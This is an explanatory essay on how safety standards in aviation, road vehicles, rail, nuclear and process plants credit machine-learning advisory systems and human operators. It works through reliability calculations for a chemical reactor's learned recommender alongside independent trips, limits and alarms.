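On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were converging at about 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. The controller, working alone in Zurich, noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS advised the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS and the Tupolev's crew followed the controller. The aircraft collided 36 seconds after the first resolution advisories, and all 71 people aboard died.

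Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, concluded in 2004 that the controller had noticed the conflict too late and that the Tupolev's crew had kept descending against TCAS's advice. It also blamed incomplete and partly contradictory rules for using TCAS. TCAS works independently of air traffic control, but both depend on the crew to carry out their instructions. Similarly, a recommender and a shift supervisor might give a reactor operator opposite instructions, so a plant needs to decide beforehand which one takes priority.

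The accident also exposed a gap in the TCAS logic. Once both aircraft were descending, TCAS could have saved them by telling the Boeing's crew to climb instead. Version 7.0 could reverse its advice, but *TCAS II version 7.1* describes cases in which it failed to do so while two converging aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other in altitude. This could happen when one crew followed a controller instead of TCAS. The program met its specification, but the specification did not deal adequately with a pilot who did the opposite of what TCAS advised.

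Engineers could correct this because the specification sets out the logic in full. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018), a change to the reversal logic was proposed in 2004, and the laboratory and an FAA technical centre were assigned to evaluate it. Their stress tests use simulations designed to find the limits of the logic. The new standard, version 7.1, followed in June 2008, six years after the collision. It also replaced the spoken advice "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "Level off, level off", because some pilots had responded to the old wording by climbing or descending faster instead of more slowly.

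A learned model has no separate rule that engineers could correct and check in this way. Researchers have trained neural networks to reproduce the large table of recommended manoeuvres in ACAS Xu, a related system for uncrewed aircraft. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) reports that a verification program called Reluplex was used to prove ten collision-avoidance properties of early versions of these networks. According to the paper, such proofs are necessary because no finite set of tests can certify a network over a very large range of inputs. The reactor's recommender also lacks an equivalent of the ACAS Xu table, which gives the intended answer for each situation.

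### EASA's levels for AI that assists people

EASA gives machine-learning systems an assurance level, which still depends on the effect of a failure, and a separate AI level, which describes how much the system does for its user. The table combines the wording EASA (2026) presented to Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September with the sub-levels in its 2024 concept paper. The reactor examples are illustrations.

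| Level | What the AI does | Sub-levels and the user's authority | Reactor example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct user interaction and no link to decisions | None | Sorting sensor data for an archive |
| 1 | Supports a person's information gathering, analysis or decisions | 1A (information) and 1B (decisions): full authority | 1A: ranking alarms. 1B: recommending that the operator open the valve |
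| 2 | Makes automatic decisions or takes automatic actions under human oversight | 2A (cooperation): full authority. 2B (collaboration): partial authority | 2A: opening the valve once the operator has decided |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | 3A: limited authority, upon an alert. 3B: no user involved | 3A: opening the valve unless an alerted operator intervenes |

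The reactor's recommender would be at EASA's Level 1B. A tool that ranks alarms would be at 1A, the lowest level with a direct user, because EASA puts organising incoming information at that level. Under ISO/IEC TR 5469, a tool that hides a credited alarm could be at the top usage level. EASA's AI levels are therefore a poor guide to danger on their own, and a low AI level does not reduce the assurance level. EASA also warns that simply placing a person "in the loop" is not enough, and tells authorities to ask whether the person's expected role is realistic in abnormal conditions.

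The 2024 concept paper limits how critical a learned component may be. EASA initially accepts supervised learning, which uses labelled examples, only below the two highest development levels, A and B. It accepts unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data, only at level D. Designers of conventional systems can sometimes lower the level of individual items by using independent parts, but EASA does not allow this inside a learned component. A learned replacement for TCAS with the same hazardous failure classification and the same level B would exceed the limit, even though a pilot carries out every manoeuvre.

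Newer proposals may relax this. In June, EASA (2026) opened for comment a third issue of the concept paper, which adds Level 3 and further techniques, including reinforcement learning. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the proposal, a system that makes operations demonstrably safer overall could have its required assurance level reduced by one. The reduction would not apply to the most catastrophic failures or take the level below a fixed minimum, and an EASA board would judge each case. This might favour a system like TCAS, which prevents far more near-collisions than it causes. But an applicant would need good evidence of the benefit before the system had a service record. The proposal includes a way to gather it called "shadow operations", in which a system runs on real data before anyone relies on it. At the reactor, shadow operation would reveal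 many false alarms but hardly any missed losses.

EASA is also drafting formal rules. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* (2025) reports that the first proposed specifications cover Levels 1 and 2, and that the agency plans a second proposal in 2026 to apply them to particular parts of aviation.

### SafeOPS: predicting go-arounds for controllers

SafeOPS, a European research project, studied a learned system that advises air traffic controllers. The system predicts whether an approaching aircraft will abandon its landing and climb away, a manoeuvre called a go-around. In Europe, an average of 3 in every 1,000 approaches end in a go-around (Beller, Humm and colleagues, 2022, *Guidelines on Decision Intelligence in Air Traffic Management*). Go-arounds are routine, but they can bring the aircraft too close to one that has just taken off. A controller warned of a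 go-around could hold the departing aircraft on the ground.

The project team did not classify the tool during development, but its final report suggests Level 1B. The team found that the tool would give controllers more time and a better picture of the traffic, and identified two drawbacks that it considered highly unlikely. A controller might clear a departure because the tool had predicted no go-around, or might cancel a take-off so late that the aircraft ran off the runway.

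The first drawback is that controllers may mistake the absence of a go-around prediction for a prediction that the aircraft will land. Beller and colleagues stress that the two are different. Suppose the tool catches 80% of go-arounds and wrongly flags 1% of landings. In 1,000 approaches it correctly predicts 2.4 go-arounds and raises about 10 false alarms, so only about one warning in five is right. When it gives no warning, a go-around still follows about once in 1,650 approaches, compared with once in 333 overall. The lack of a warning is mildly reassuring, but a controller who treats it as permission to use a tighter gap could easily lose more safety than the warnings add.

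Some controllers told the team that they would be happy with a fast, reliable indication that a go-around had already begun. Pilots often report go-arounds late because they fly the aircraft first and talk afterwards, and in bad visibility the controller may not notice one immediately. Such a detector needs no machine-learned prediction, and the team conceded that it would be easier to approve. Under the project's first guideline, developers should therefore look for a conventional solution before choosing machine learning.

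The team measured how many of the tool's predictions were right and how many go-arounds it caught, but did not study its reliability thoroughly or do a full safety assessment. SafeOPS therefore shows how to classify such a tool under EASA's scheme, but not an example of one that has earned an assurance level. Its preliminary risk model assumes controllers use the extra time well, so the estimated benefit includes human performance, as with TCAS.

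### Road vehicles: credit for the driver's control

The road-vehicle standard, ISO 26262, explicitly accounts for the driver's ability to avoid harm when setting safety requirements. Engineers rate each hazardous event by severity (how bad the injuries could be), exposure (how often the vehicle is in a situation where the failure would be dangerous) and controllability (how likely the driver or others are to avoid the harm). The three ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A, the lowest, to D.

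Take a system that tells a driver on a motorway whether the next lane is free. Wrong advice could cause a fatal crash, and lane changes are frequent, so severity and exposure both get the highest rating. The level then depends only on controllability:

| Class | Meaning | Share of drivers able to avoid the harm | Level for the lane adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | Controllable in general | Practically all | No ASIL |
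| C1 | Simply controllable | 99% or more | ASIL B |
| C2 | Normally controllable | 90% to below 99% | ASIL C |
| C3 | Difficult to control or uncontrollable | Below 90% | ASIL D |

If nearly every driver checks the mirror and sees the other car, the same software needs ASIL B instead of ASIL D. The boundaries resemble those for operators in process plants. A human failure rate of one in ten lowers the requirement by one level, and a rate of one in a hundred lowers it by two.

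Controllability is hard to demonstrate by experiment. By the zero-failure formula, a test would need 29 drivers, all of whom avoid the crash, to support C2 with 95% confidence, and 299 to support C1. The standard's guidance describes tests with 20 drivers, which can show with the same confidence only that about 85% of drivers would avoid the crash. Engineers therefore often rely on expert judgement, especially for C1.

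Drivers' growing trust in advice can also undermine its controllability rating. A driver can feel brakes pulling to one side and correct for them, but a driver who has received correct lane advice for a year may stop checking the mirror and so miss any sign that the advice is wrong. The engineers would then have lowered the software's level because drivers check, even though using the software had weakened that habit. A controllability rating for advice should come from drivers who have grown used to it, and engineers who have already used the mirror check to obtain C1 should not count it again as a safeguard.

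ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adds output insufficiencies to the random hardware errors and systematic errors covered by the original standard. The lane adviser has an output insufficiency if its model overlooks motorcycles in heavy rain even though the hardware works and the developers made no programming mistake. Engineers handle such problems largely with the methods of ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise when a function has no fault but is not good enough for its surroundings.

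Under ISO/PAS 8800, developers are expected to address these errors by setting safety requirements for the model, showing that the data are suitable and complete enough, designing the vehicle to limit the effects of wrong outputs, and collecting evidence for an assurance argument. The specification has no table that converts an ASIL into a permitted rate of wrong answers, so developers must derive that rate from the risk they consider acceptable for the vehicle.

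### Rail: basic integrity

Railway standards have a grade below SIL 1 called "basic integrity". Under EN 50126-2, the European standard on railway safety, a function gets this grade if it is allowed to fail dangerously more often than 10⁻⁵ times an hour, or if it is not related to safety. Older railway software standards called this grade SIL 0. EN 50716, the railway software standard of 2023, still requires developers to specify, test and document basic-integrity software and to control changes to it. IEC 61508 has no equivalent grade for a safety function that misses SIL 1.

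A driver advisory system, which recommends speeds that save energy and keep the train on time, can have basic integrity as long as something else enforces the speed limits and signals. It might advise the driver to coast for 3 kilometres because the train ahead is late. On many European lines, the European Train Control System (ETCS) calculates how fast and how far a train may safely travel, and brakes automatically if the driver goes too fast. Its core protective functions have SIL 4. If the adviser recommends 140 km/h where the limit is 100 and the driver follows the advice without noticing the error, ETCS brakes the train.

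The low grade therefore depends more on automatic protection than on the driver's judgement. A fleet of 500 trains, each running 5,000 hours a year, runs 2.5 million hours in total. At 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour, their advisory systems would fail dangerously 25 times a year, and basic integrity permits a higher rate. On a line without automatic speed protection, the driver would be the only barrier against those errors. The railway would then need to show that drivers reliably reject wrong advice, or give the advisory system a higher grade.

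European rail rules allow designers to count barriers when they set the target. The strictest target for new technical systems, 10⁻⁹ failures an hour, applies if a failure can cause a catastrophic accident without any further failure. A driver who has the time and information to intervene can count as a barrier and make the target less strict, though for driver advice the automatic protection usually provides most of the risk reduction.

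By the same reasoning, the reactor's production optimiser could get the railway grade of basic integrity if an independent device enforced a minimum coolant flow. The emergency recommender is a weaker candidate because the plant relies on its advice to reduce risk. With the trip in place, though, the advice does not have to meet SIL 1, and basic integrity would at least give the recommender's software some defined requirements.

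### Nuclear: relying on the operator raises the grade

Nuclear engineers classify a control-room system by the part its functions play in preventing or limiting an accident. The international standard for this classification, IEC 61226, puts functions with a principal role in safety in category A, those that complement category A functions in category B, and those with an auxiliary or indirect role in category C. Category A includes the information and controls that operators need for specified manual actions without which the plant cannot reach a safe state.

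US practice follows similar logic for instruments. The NRC's guidance on accident monitoring puts measurements in its strictest category if they prompt a planned manual action that operators must take after an accident and that no automatic control can take for them. Those instruments must be qualified for accident conditions, with redundancy and reliable power. These requirements do not apply to displays that only add convenience. Dependence on the operator in a nuclear plant therefore raises the requirements for whatever the operator has to read, whereas a capable driver in a road vehicle lowers the level of the software.

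Operator support systems that recommend actions usually fall below the highest category because the plant does not depend on them. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the NRC required control rooms to have a safety parameter display system, which gathers the most important readings in one place. The display did not have to meet the standards for safety-grade equipment, but it had to be isolated from the safety systems, and crews had to train for accidents both with and without it.

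Computerised procedures get similar treatment. Some only display the written steps, while others read the plant's instruments, check whether the conditions for a step are met and recommend the next one. Westinghouse's AP1000 reactor runs its computerised procedures on equipment that is not safety-grade, with paper procedures as a backup. This arrangement works only while crews can still use the paper procedures competently, so the software's lower grade means crews must be trained to use them.

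Nuclear designers credit operators' actions mainly when showing that a plant meets its safety requirements, and they limit that credit by time. Many assume no operator action in the first 30 minutes after an accident begins, so automatic systems must cope alone until then. Under that rule, the chemical reactor's operator, who has to open the emergency valve within 30 minutes, would get no credit, however good the advice. If a nuclear plant's operators had more time but a learned recommender was their only prompt for a necessary action, the recommender would belong in category A. Its developers would then have to meet IEC 60880, the strictest nuclear software standard, which calls for predictable behaviour that reviewers can trace to written requirements.

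## Whether a recommender can be credited without an independent safeguard

A railway's driver advisory system can have a low safety integrity level because automatic brakes protect the train if the advice is wrong. An automatic shutdown (trip) can justify a low level for a reactor's recommender too, but only if it still works when something disables or misleads the recommender. If one fault can defeat both, an analyst cannot calculate the probability of both failing by multiplying their individual failure probabilities.

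### What makes a safeguard independent

AIChE's *Independent Protection Layer*, a glossary entry from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, defines such a layer as a device, system or action that can prevent an accident and that neither the initiating event nor any other layer can impair. In a layer of protection analysis, the chain from the recommender's sensor to the emergency valve counts as one layer, with a PFD of 0.129, and the trip as another, so the frequency of explosions is:

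0.1 per year × 0.129 × 0.005 ≈ 6.4 × 10⁻⁵ per year

Primatech, a process-safety consultancy, calls the independence of the layers a fundamental assumption of this method. Common-cause failures violate this assumption. To be independent of the recommender, the trip needs its own sensor, its own logic and its own final element (the valve or switch that acts on the process). The trip must also act without waiting for the operator's decision.

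| Arrangement | Explosions a year | Multiple of the tolerable 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| Recommender and operator alone | 1.3 × 10⁻² | 129 |
| Trip alone | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 5 |
| Both, with separate transmitters | 6.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.64 |
| Both, with a shared transmitter | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.4 |

In the last row, the trip and the recommender read the same temperature transmitter, which has a PFD of 0.002. When it fails, neither responds. When it works, an explosion requires a failure in the rest of the trip (0.003) and in the rest of the chain (0.127):

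0.1 × (0.002 + 0.998 × 0.003 × 0.127) ≈ 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ per year

The shared transmitter accounts for more than four fifths of this figure. A second transmitter would bring the reactor back within its target unless too many failures had a shared cause, such as a calibration mistake, that disabled both. Reliability engineers call the share of failures with a common cause the beta factor. If it were 5% for these transmitters, explosions would occur about 7.3 × 10⁻⁵ times a year. The reactor would miss its target if the beta factor exceeded about 20%.

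Sharing a valve would be worse. If the trip opened the emergency cooling valve instead of stopping the feed, failures of that valve alone, at a PFD of 0.01, would cause 10⁻³ explosions a year, ten times the tolerable frequency. A trip that needed the operator's confirmation would fail whenever the operator did not give it, including when the operator trusted bad advice. The trip's logic should not run on the recommender's computer or take its settings from there.

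The initiating event can also disable a layer. If one loss of cooling in ten results from a power cut that also shuts down the recommender, the chain's PFD rises from 0.129 to 0.216, and explosions reach 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ a year even if the trip is unaffected. HSE warns that protective measures that need a continued supply, such as emergency cooling, are particularly vulnerable to such failures. A trip that only stops the feed can use a valve that closes when the power fails.

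### What a trip, a limit and an alarm can stop

Three kinds of safeguard suit a recommender, and each stops different errors: a conventional trip, a rule-based limit on what the recommender may propose, and a separate alarm.

| Safeguard | Recommender omits needed advice | Operator ignores correct advice | Operator follows harmful advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it, but each case is an extra demand on the trip |
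| Limit | No effect | No effect | Stops it if a rule covers the action |
| Separate alarm | Stops it if the operator responds | Gives a second prompt | Sounds only after the cooling has failed |

The trip covers the most failures because it responds to the reactor's temperature, whatever the recommender or the operator did. But a trip set for a gradual rise in temperature may act too slowly if the operator follows bad advice and stops all the coolant at once, so its designers need to know what the recommender can propose.

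The alarm relies on the same operator and valve as the recommender, so multiplying their PFDs understates the combined PFD. An analyst can easily overlook this. Suppose the alarm has its own flow sensor and its equipment fails on 2% of demands. With the operator and valve included, the alarm's chain has a PFD of 0.127. Multiplying this by the recommender's 0.129 gives 0.016, which is well within the SIL 1 range. However, the two chains differ only in how they prompt the operator. If either prompt is enough, both are missing on only about 0.04% of demands, but the operator still fails on 10% and the valve on 1%. The correct PFD is 0.109, nearly seven times the product.

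The alarm is most useful when the recommender is worse than its developers believe. If the recommender began to miss 30% of losses, the chain's PFD would rise to 0.378 without the alarm but only to 0.114 with it. This assumes that the crew still acts on an alarm that comes without advice.

TR 5469 describes three architectures for controlling an AI component. In the first, a monitor detects unsafe behaviour and switches to a back-up function built without AI. In the second, a supervisor restricts the component to a safe set of actions. The third combines several models by voting or aggregation. According to TR 5469, any one of them may be sufficient, and they can also be combined.

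Voting between models does little to protect this reactor. Even if a second model caught every loss that the first one missed, the chain's PFD would fall only to 0.111, because the operator causes most of the failures. The models would also need to be diverse enough to avoid the same mistakes. TR 5469 suggests measures such as using different teams, labelling rules, training data, sensors and types of AI. Two models trained on one simulator would both learn its errors. If a monitor also uses AI, its developers have to justify its independence from the model it watches.

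### Harmful advice and the limit that could block it

The calculation so far covers only losses of cooling that the recommender did not cause. Suppose it also advises during normal running and makes 1,000 recommendations a year, about three a day. If 0.1% of them would cause a loss of cooling and the operator follows half of those, the advice places 0.5 extra demands a year on the trip:

1,000 × 0.001 × 0.5 × 0.005 = 2.5 × 10⁻³ explosions per year

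Including the 6.4 × 10⁻⁵ from other losses of cooling, the total is about 2.6 × 10⁻³, or 26 times the tolerable frequency. With the trip alone, the frequency would be 5 × 10⁻⁴, so the recommender raises it about fivefold, even though 99.9% of its recommendations are harmless and its emergency advice is usually right.

The recommender makes the reactor safer than the trip alone does only if it causes fewer than 0.087 losses of cooling a year, or about one every 11 years. If engineers treat its everyday advice as ordinary process control outside IEC 61508, the lowest rate they may claim is 0.088 a year. At that claimed rate, the harm from its everyday advice would cancel the whole benefit of its emergency advice.

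The plant could improve the trip to handle the extra demands, but this would take a PFD just below 2 × 10⁻⁴, which is about 25 times better than now and well inside the SIL 3 band. Adding a limit on harmful advice is probably easier. With the current trip, the plant can tolerate 0.007 losses of cooling a year from bad advice, so the limit can let through at most about one harmful action in 70. A limit with a PFD of 0.01, at the strict end of SIL 1, would bring the total to 8.9 × 10⁻⁵ explosions a year.

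The limit must be independent of the trip as well as the recommender. Suppose the limit allows the operator to shut off the cooling pump whenever the reactor is cold, and gets the temperature from the trip's transmitter. If the transmitter sticks at a low reading, the limit lets the operator shut off the pump while the reactor is hot, and the trip does not respond when the reactor overheats. This combination alone would cause 0.5 × 0.002 = 10⁻³ explosions a year, ten times the tolerable frequency.

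A filter on the recommender's output can check a proposal such as "reduce coolant flow to 40%" against a minimum, but it may miss the same proposal in a paragraph of free text. The recommender should therefore choose from a fixed list of actions. An interlock on the pump's controls is stronger because it blocks the action whether the idea came from the recommender or the operator. HSE describes interlocks as protection against hazardous actions by an operator or a control system.

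Simple limits can make the recommender less useful. TR 5469 warns that a component under tight limits can end up imitating the limiter, which removes the reason for using AI. For example, if the minimum coolant flow is close to the normal flow, the recommender can never save much energy. Limits that depend on the reactor's current state allow a wider range of recommendations, but they have to account for delay. If the temperature rises by 2 °C a minute without cooling and emergency measures take ten minutes to work, the limit must act at least 20 °C below the danger point. Control engineers can use mathematical conditions called barrier functions to calculate a set of states from which a conventional controller can always keep the process safe. TR 5469 notes that such sets are typically conservative.

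A limit also cannot supply advice that the recommender has left out, so the reactor needs the limit for harmful advice and the trip for everything else.

### The argument that a recommender can earn no SIL

Some engineers might accept all this and still ask whether a very good recommender could earn a SIL without a safeguard. The argument that it cannot has five premises:

- Only a complete safety function can have a SIL, and the function here includes the operator and the valve.
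- A SIL 1 function needs software with a systematic capability of at least SC 1, which a learned model cannot obtain.
- Good test results do not make up for a missing systematic capability.
- The operator fails too often for the complete function to reach SIL 1.
- The operator is not an independent check on the advice, so human judgement does not make up for weak software.

Either inadequate software or an unreliable operator is enough to rule out a SIL for the recommender, so anyone defending a SIL has to answer both objections.

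A supplier might answer the premise about complete functions by arguing that the recommender's task ends at the screen. If the safety function were only to alert the operator, the sensor and the model together would have a PFD of 0.022, which is within the SIL 1 band. Aviation regulators assign a software level to TCAS on its own, although a pilot has to carry out its advice.

Alerting the operator is only part of a safety function, because an alert cannot by itself cool a reactor. HSE similarly includes the operator's response, and the equipment the operator uses, in an alarm function. The supplier could claim at most a systematic capability for the software. According to IEC, the third edition of the standard distinguishes this capability more clearly from the SIL that a function requires.

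### Whether learned software can have a systematic capability

Lundteigen says the work-process requirements are meant to keep the effect of systematic faults negligible compared with the SIL. The recommender's known errors are not negligible. It misses 2% of losses, a fifth of what SIL 1 allows for the whole function and twice what SIL 2 allows.

The best counterexample is a learned model simple enough to check. Suppose a training algorithm chooses the numbers a and b in the rule "advise opening the valve if coolant flow falls below a, or if the temperature rises faster than b". Engineers can read the rule, check a and b against the known chemistry and adopt the result as a written specification. They can then develop the software in the ordinary way, and it hardly matters that an algorithm proposed the numbers. TR 5469 makes a similar point about models based on a known scientific relationship,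 which can be transparent and sufficiently complete.

This objection is correct, so the premise should apply only to models too complex to trace to a specification. This exception helps the plant less than might be hoped, though, because a rule with two thresholds is close to a conventional alarm. Developers sometimes train a simple model to imitate a complex one, and TR 5469 reports that a linear model trained this way can perform almost as well. The simple model would also miss slow blockages if the complex one did, but reviewers could at least see that nothing in it responds to a slow drift. Smaller neural networks would help less, since even these usually have too many parameters to trace each one to a requirement.

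Class II of TR 5469 offers another option by letting developers fill the gaps in existing standards with additional methods. If the third edition keeps its draft wording, a small network could have a recognised route within a few years. The route is incomplete for now because that edition and ISO/IEC TS 22440, on which the route depends, are unfinished.

The classes may also be a poor guide to which models should be allowed the route. KAN's *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, an article by two specialists at a German occupational safety institute, criticised an earlier draft of TR 5469. It objected that a technology's class depended on compliance with functional safety standards and not on the technology's own features, although the report existed because those standards did not address AI. It also objected that the usage levels ignored the actual risk. A recommender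 that could cause an explosion would be at the same level as one that could only spoil a batch. The published report kept the classes and usage levels, so an assessor should ask for the evidence behind a class II label.

### Test results and assurance cases as substitutes

The recommender needs only 29 failure-free simulated demands to support a claim that its PFD is below 0.1. A developer may reasonably ask why this counts for less than following a list of approved programming techniques. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* strengthens the question by noting that safety standards define no measure of how effective their software techniques are. So nobody can check whether a new method for AI is as effective as the old ones at the same SIL. The paper puts the usual error rate of learned models on common classification tasks between 10⁻¹ and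 10⁻³, which is far too high for SIL 4 but covers the bands for SIL 1 and SIL 2.

Under TR 5469, statistics can also help justify class II and even class III models. For rare events with severe consequences, it recommends including more test cases than would occur naturally. If slow blockages cause 1% of the reactor's losses of cooling, testers could make them half of the test cases. A model that missed every blockage and nothing else would then fail half the test, which would reveal the weakness. To estimate the model's overall PFD, the testers would reweight the results to the natural proportions and get 0.01.

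At SIL 1, the claim that test results cannot replace systematic capability is mainly a rule of the standard, which does accept evidence from service in its proof-from-use route. The rule is still reasonable because tests reveal little about conditions their designers did not think of, whereas a specification and a design review may reveal that the software has no way of handling them. Reviewers can do little of this checking on a complex model, so it has to rely on tests more than conventional software does.

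An assurance case could combine both kinds of evidence, because it connects a main claim to the evidence and states its assumptions. For the reactor, the main claim might be that explosions occur no more than 10⁻⁴ times a year. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone* proposes a general structure. In this structure, the developers first show that they have avoided learned models as far as reasonably practicable and have reduced the consequences of the model's failures, for example with fault tolerance and plausibility checks. They then show that the model's failure probabilities are as low as reasonably practicable and meet the target.

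This is the most promising alternative to a SIL, but it gives little support to a recommender without a safeguard. A reactor with no trip would fail the requirement to reduce the consequences unless its owners could show that adding one was not reasonably practicable, which would be difficult because conventional trips are common.

The paper also proposes checking the assumptions in service with measurements called safety performance indicators. At the reactor, these would work much better for harmful advice than for missing advice. If the assurance case assumes one harmful recommendation a year, a review of all 1,000 recommendations would soon show whether the true number is nearer ten. But the plant would wait ten years on average for a single loss of cooling against which to check an assumption that the model misses 2% of them.

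Assessors have no agreed test for when an assurance argument is good enough to credit a recommender without an independent safeguard. One review found "no plausible justification" for relying on existing techniques for quantifying confidence in such arguments when deciding whether to deploy critical systems. Few people know both safety assurance and data science well enough to judge the arguments.

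*The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from the British engineering institution IET, concludes that AI needs "alternative safety arguments" because its methods differ so much from those in conventional standards. It organises an assurance case around ten topics, including data, human factors and maintenance. British regulators can accept an argument from first principles where no suitable standard exists, although IET recommends a precautionary approach if the consequences could be severe. A plant might therefore get a recommender accepted without a SIL, but this would be a judgement about the plant's risk and would not entitle the supplier to advertise the recommender as having a SIL.

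### The operator as a component and as a check

The premise about the operator's reliability is harder to avoid because it doesn't depend on the quality of the software. Even if the simple two-threshold rule earned SC 1 and never missed a loss of cooling, the chain would still fall short of SIL 1.

An operator failure probability of 0.01 would be an exception. A plant with a simple model, a well-drilled crew and plenty of time to respond might use it to reach SIL 1, but the chain would still fall far short of the reactor's full risk reduction factor of 1,000.

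Letting the model open the valve without the operator would lower the PFD for losses of cooling from 0.129 to 0.032. But if the model could also carry out its everyday recommendations, nobody would reject the harmful ones. Extra demands on the trip would double to one a year, and explosions from harmful advice would double to 5 × 10⁻³ a year. A plant that automates the model's emergency response should therefore not give the model control of anything else.

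Operators sometimes catch errors, and one who has a separate flow meter and writes down a judgement before seeing the advice has some independence. If such an operator followed only one harmful recommendation in five, explosions from harmful advice would fall from 2.5 × 10⁻³ to 10⁻³ a year. To stay within the reactor's target without a limit, the operator could follow only about one harmful recommendation in 140. No experiment described so far comes near that rate, so the argument still holds if the claim that the operator is "no independent check" is weakened to "not a reliable enough check".

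### Credit of up to ten without a SIL

An analyst can still give the recommender some credit after denying it a SIL. The reactor's chain reduces risk by a factor of 7.8, so it could qualify as one of HSE's low-integrity alarm functions, which may claim a factor of up to ten. This calculation does not require a trip, but the chain alone leaves the reactor far above its target.

The recommender and operator could be enough for a milder hazard. Suppose a loss of cooling in another vessel could only cause minor burns, and the plant tolerates one such event in 50 years. The frequency would have to fall from 0.1 to 0.02 a year, a factor of five, which the recommender and operator could provide alone. The IEC's draft third edition would leave such a system outside the standard because the system needs neither a SIL nor another safeguard. The plant would still have to keep harmful advice rare enough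 that it causes no more burns than the recommender prevents.

Credit below SIL 1 still requires evidence. AIChE lists seven attributes of an independent protection layer: independence, functionality, integrity, reliability, regular validation and auditing, access security, and management of change. The last two need particular attention in a recommender. Someone who can edit its thresholds, training data or written instructions can change its advice without touching any equipment in the control room. A supplier's routine update can replace the model the plant tested. The analyst should withdraw the credit after such an update until the plant has repeated its tests.

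### What the trip changes

Adding the trip lowers the risk reduction factor required of the chain from 1,000 to five. It does not make the recommender more reliable, and the chain's PFD remains 0.129. Evidence that the chain provides a factor of five must still come from tests of the model and drills with the crew.

The trip makes errors in that evidence less dangerous. If the recommender missed 30% of losses instead of 2%, explosions would rise to 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ a year with the trip and to 3.8 × 10⁻² without it. A regulator could therefore reasonably accept less certain evidence when there is an independent trip. But an analyst who has already used the trip to lower the requirement should not also use it to raise the recommender's credit, because that would count the same safeguard twice.

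The plant may not need the credit. If the trip were tested every two months instead of every year, it alone would reduce explosions to about 8 × 10⁻⁵ a year, which is within the target. On the cautious reading, however, the trip would then have to meet SIL 3, which would require at least a second transmitter and software with a systematic capability of SC 3, as well as the more frequent tests. Crediting the recommender lets the plant avoid roughly these changes, because the trip can stay at SIL 2. But the plant must then keep demonstrating that a trained model and a changing crew will succeed in at least four out of five emergencies, even though such emergencies hardly ever happen.
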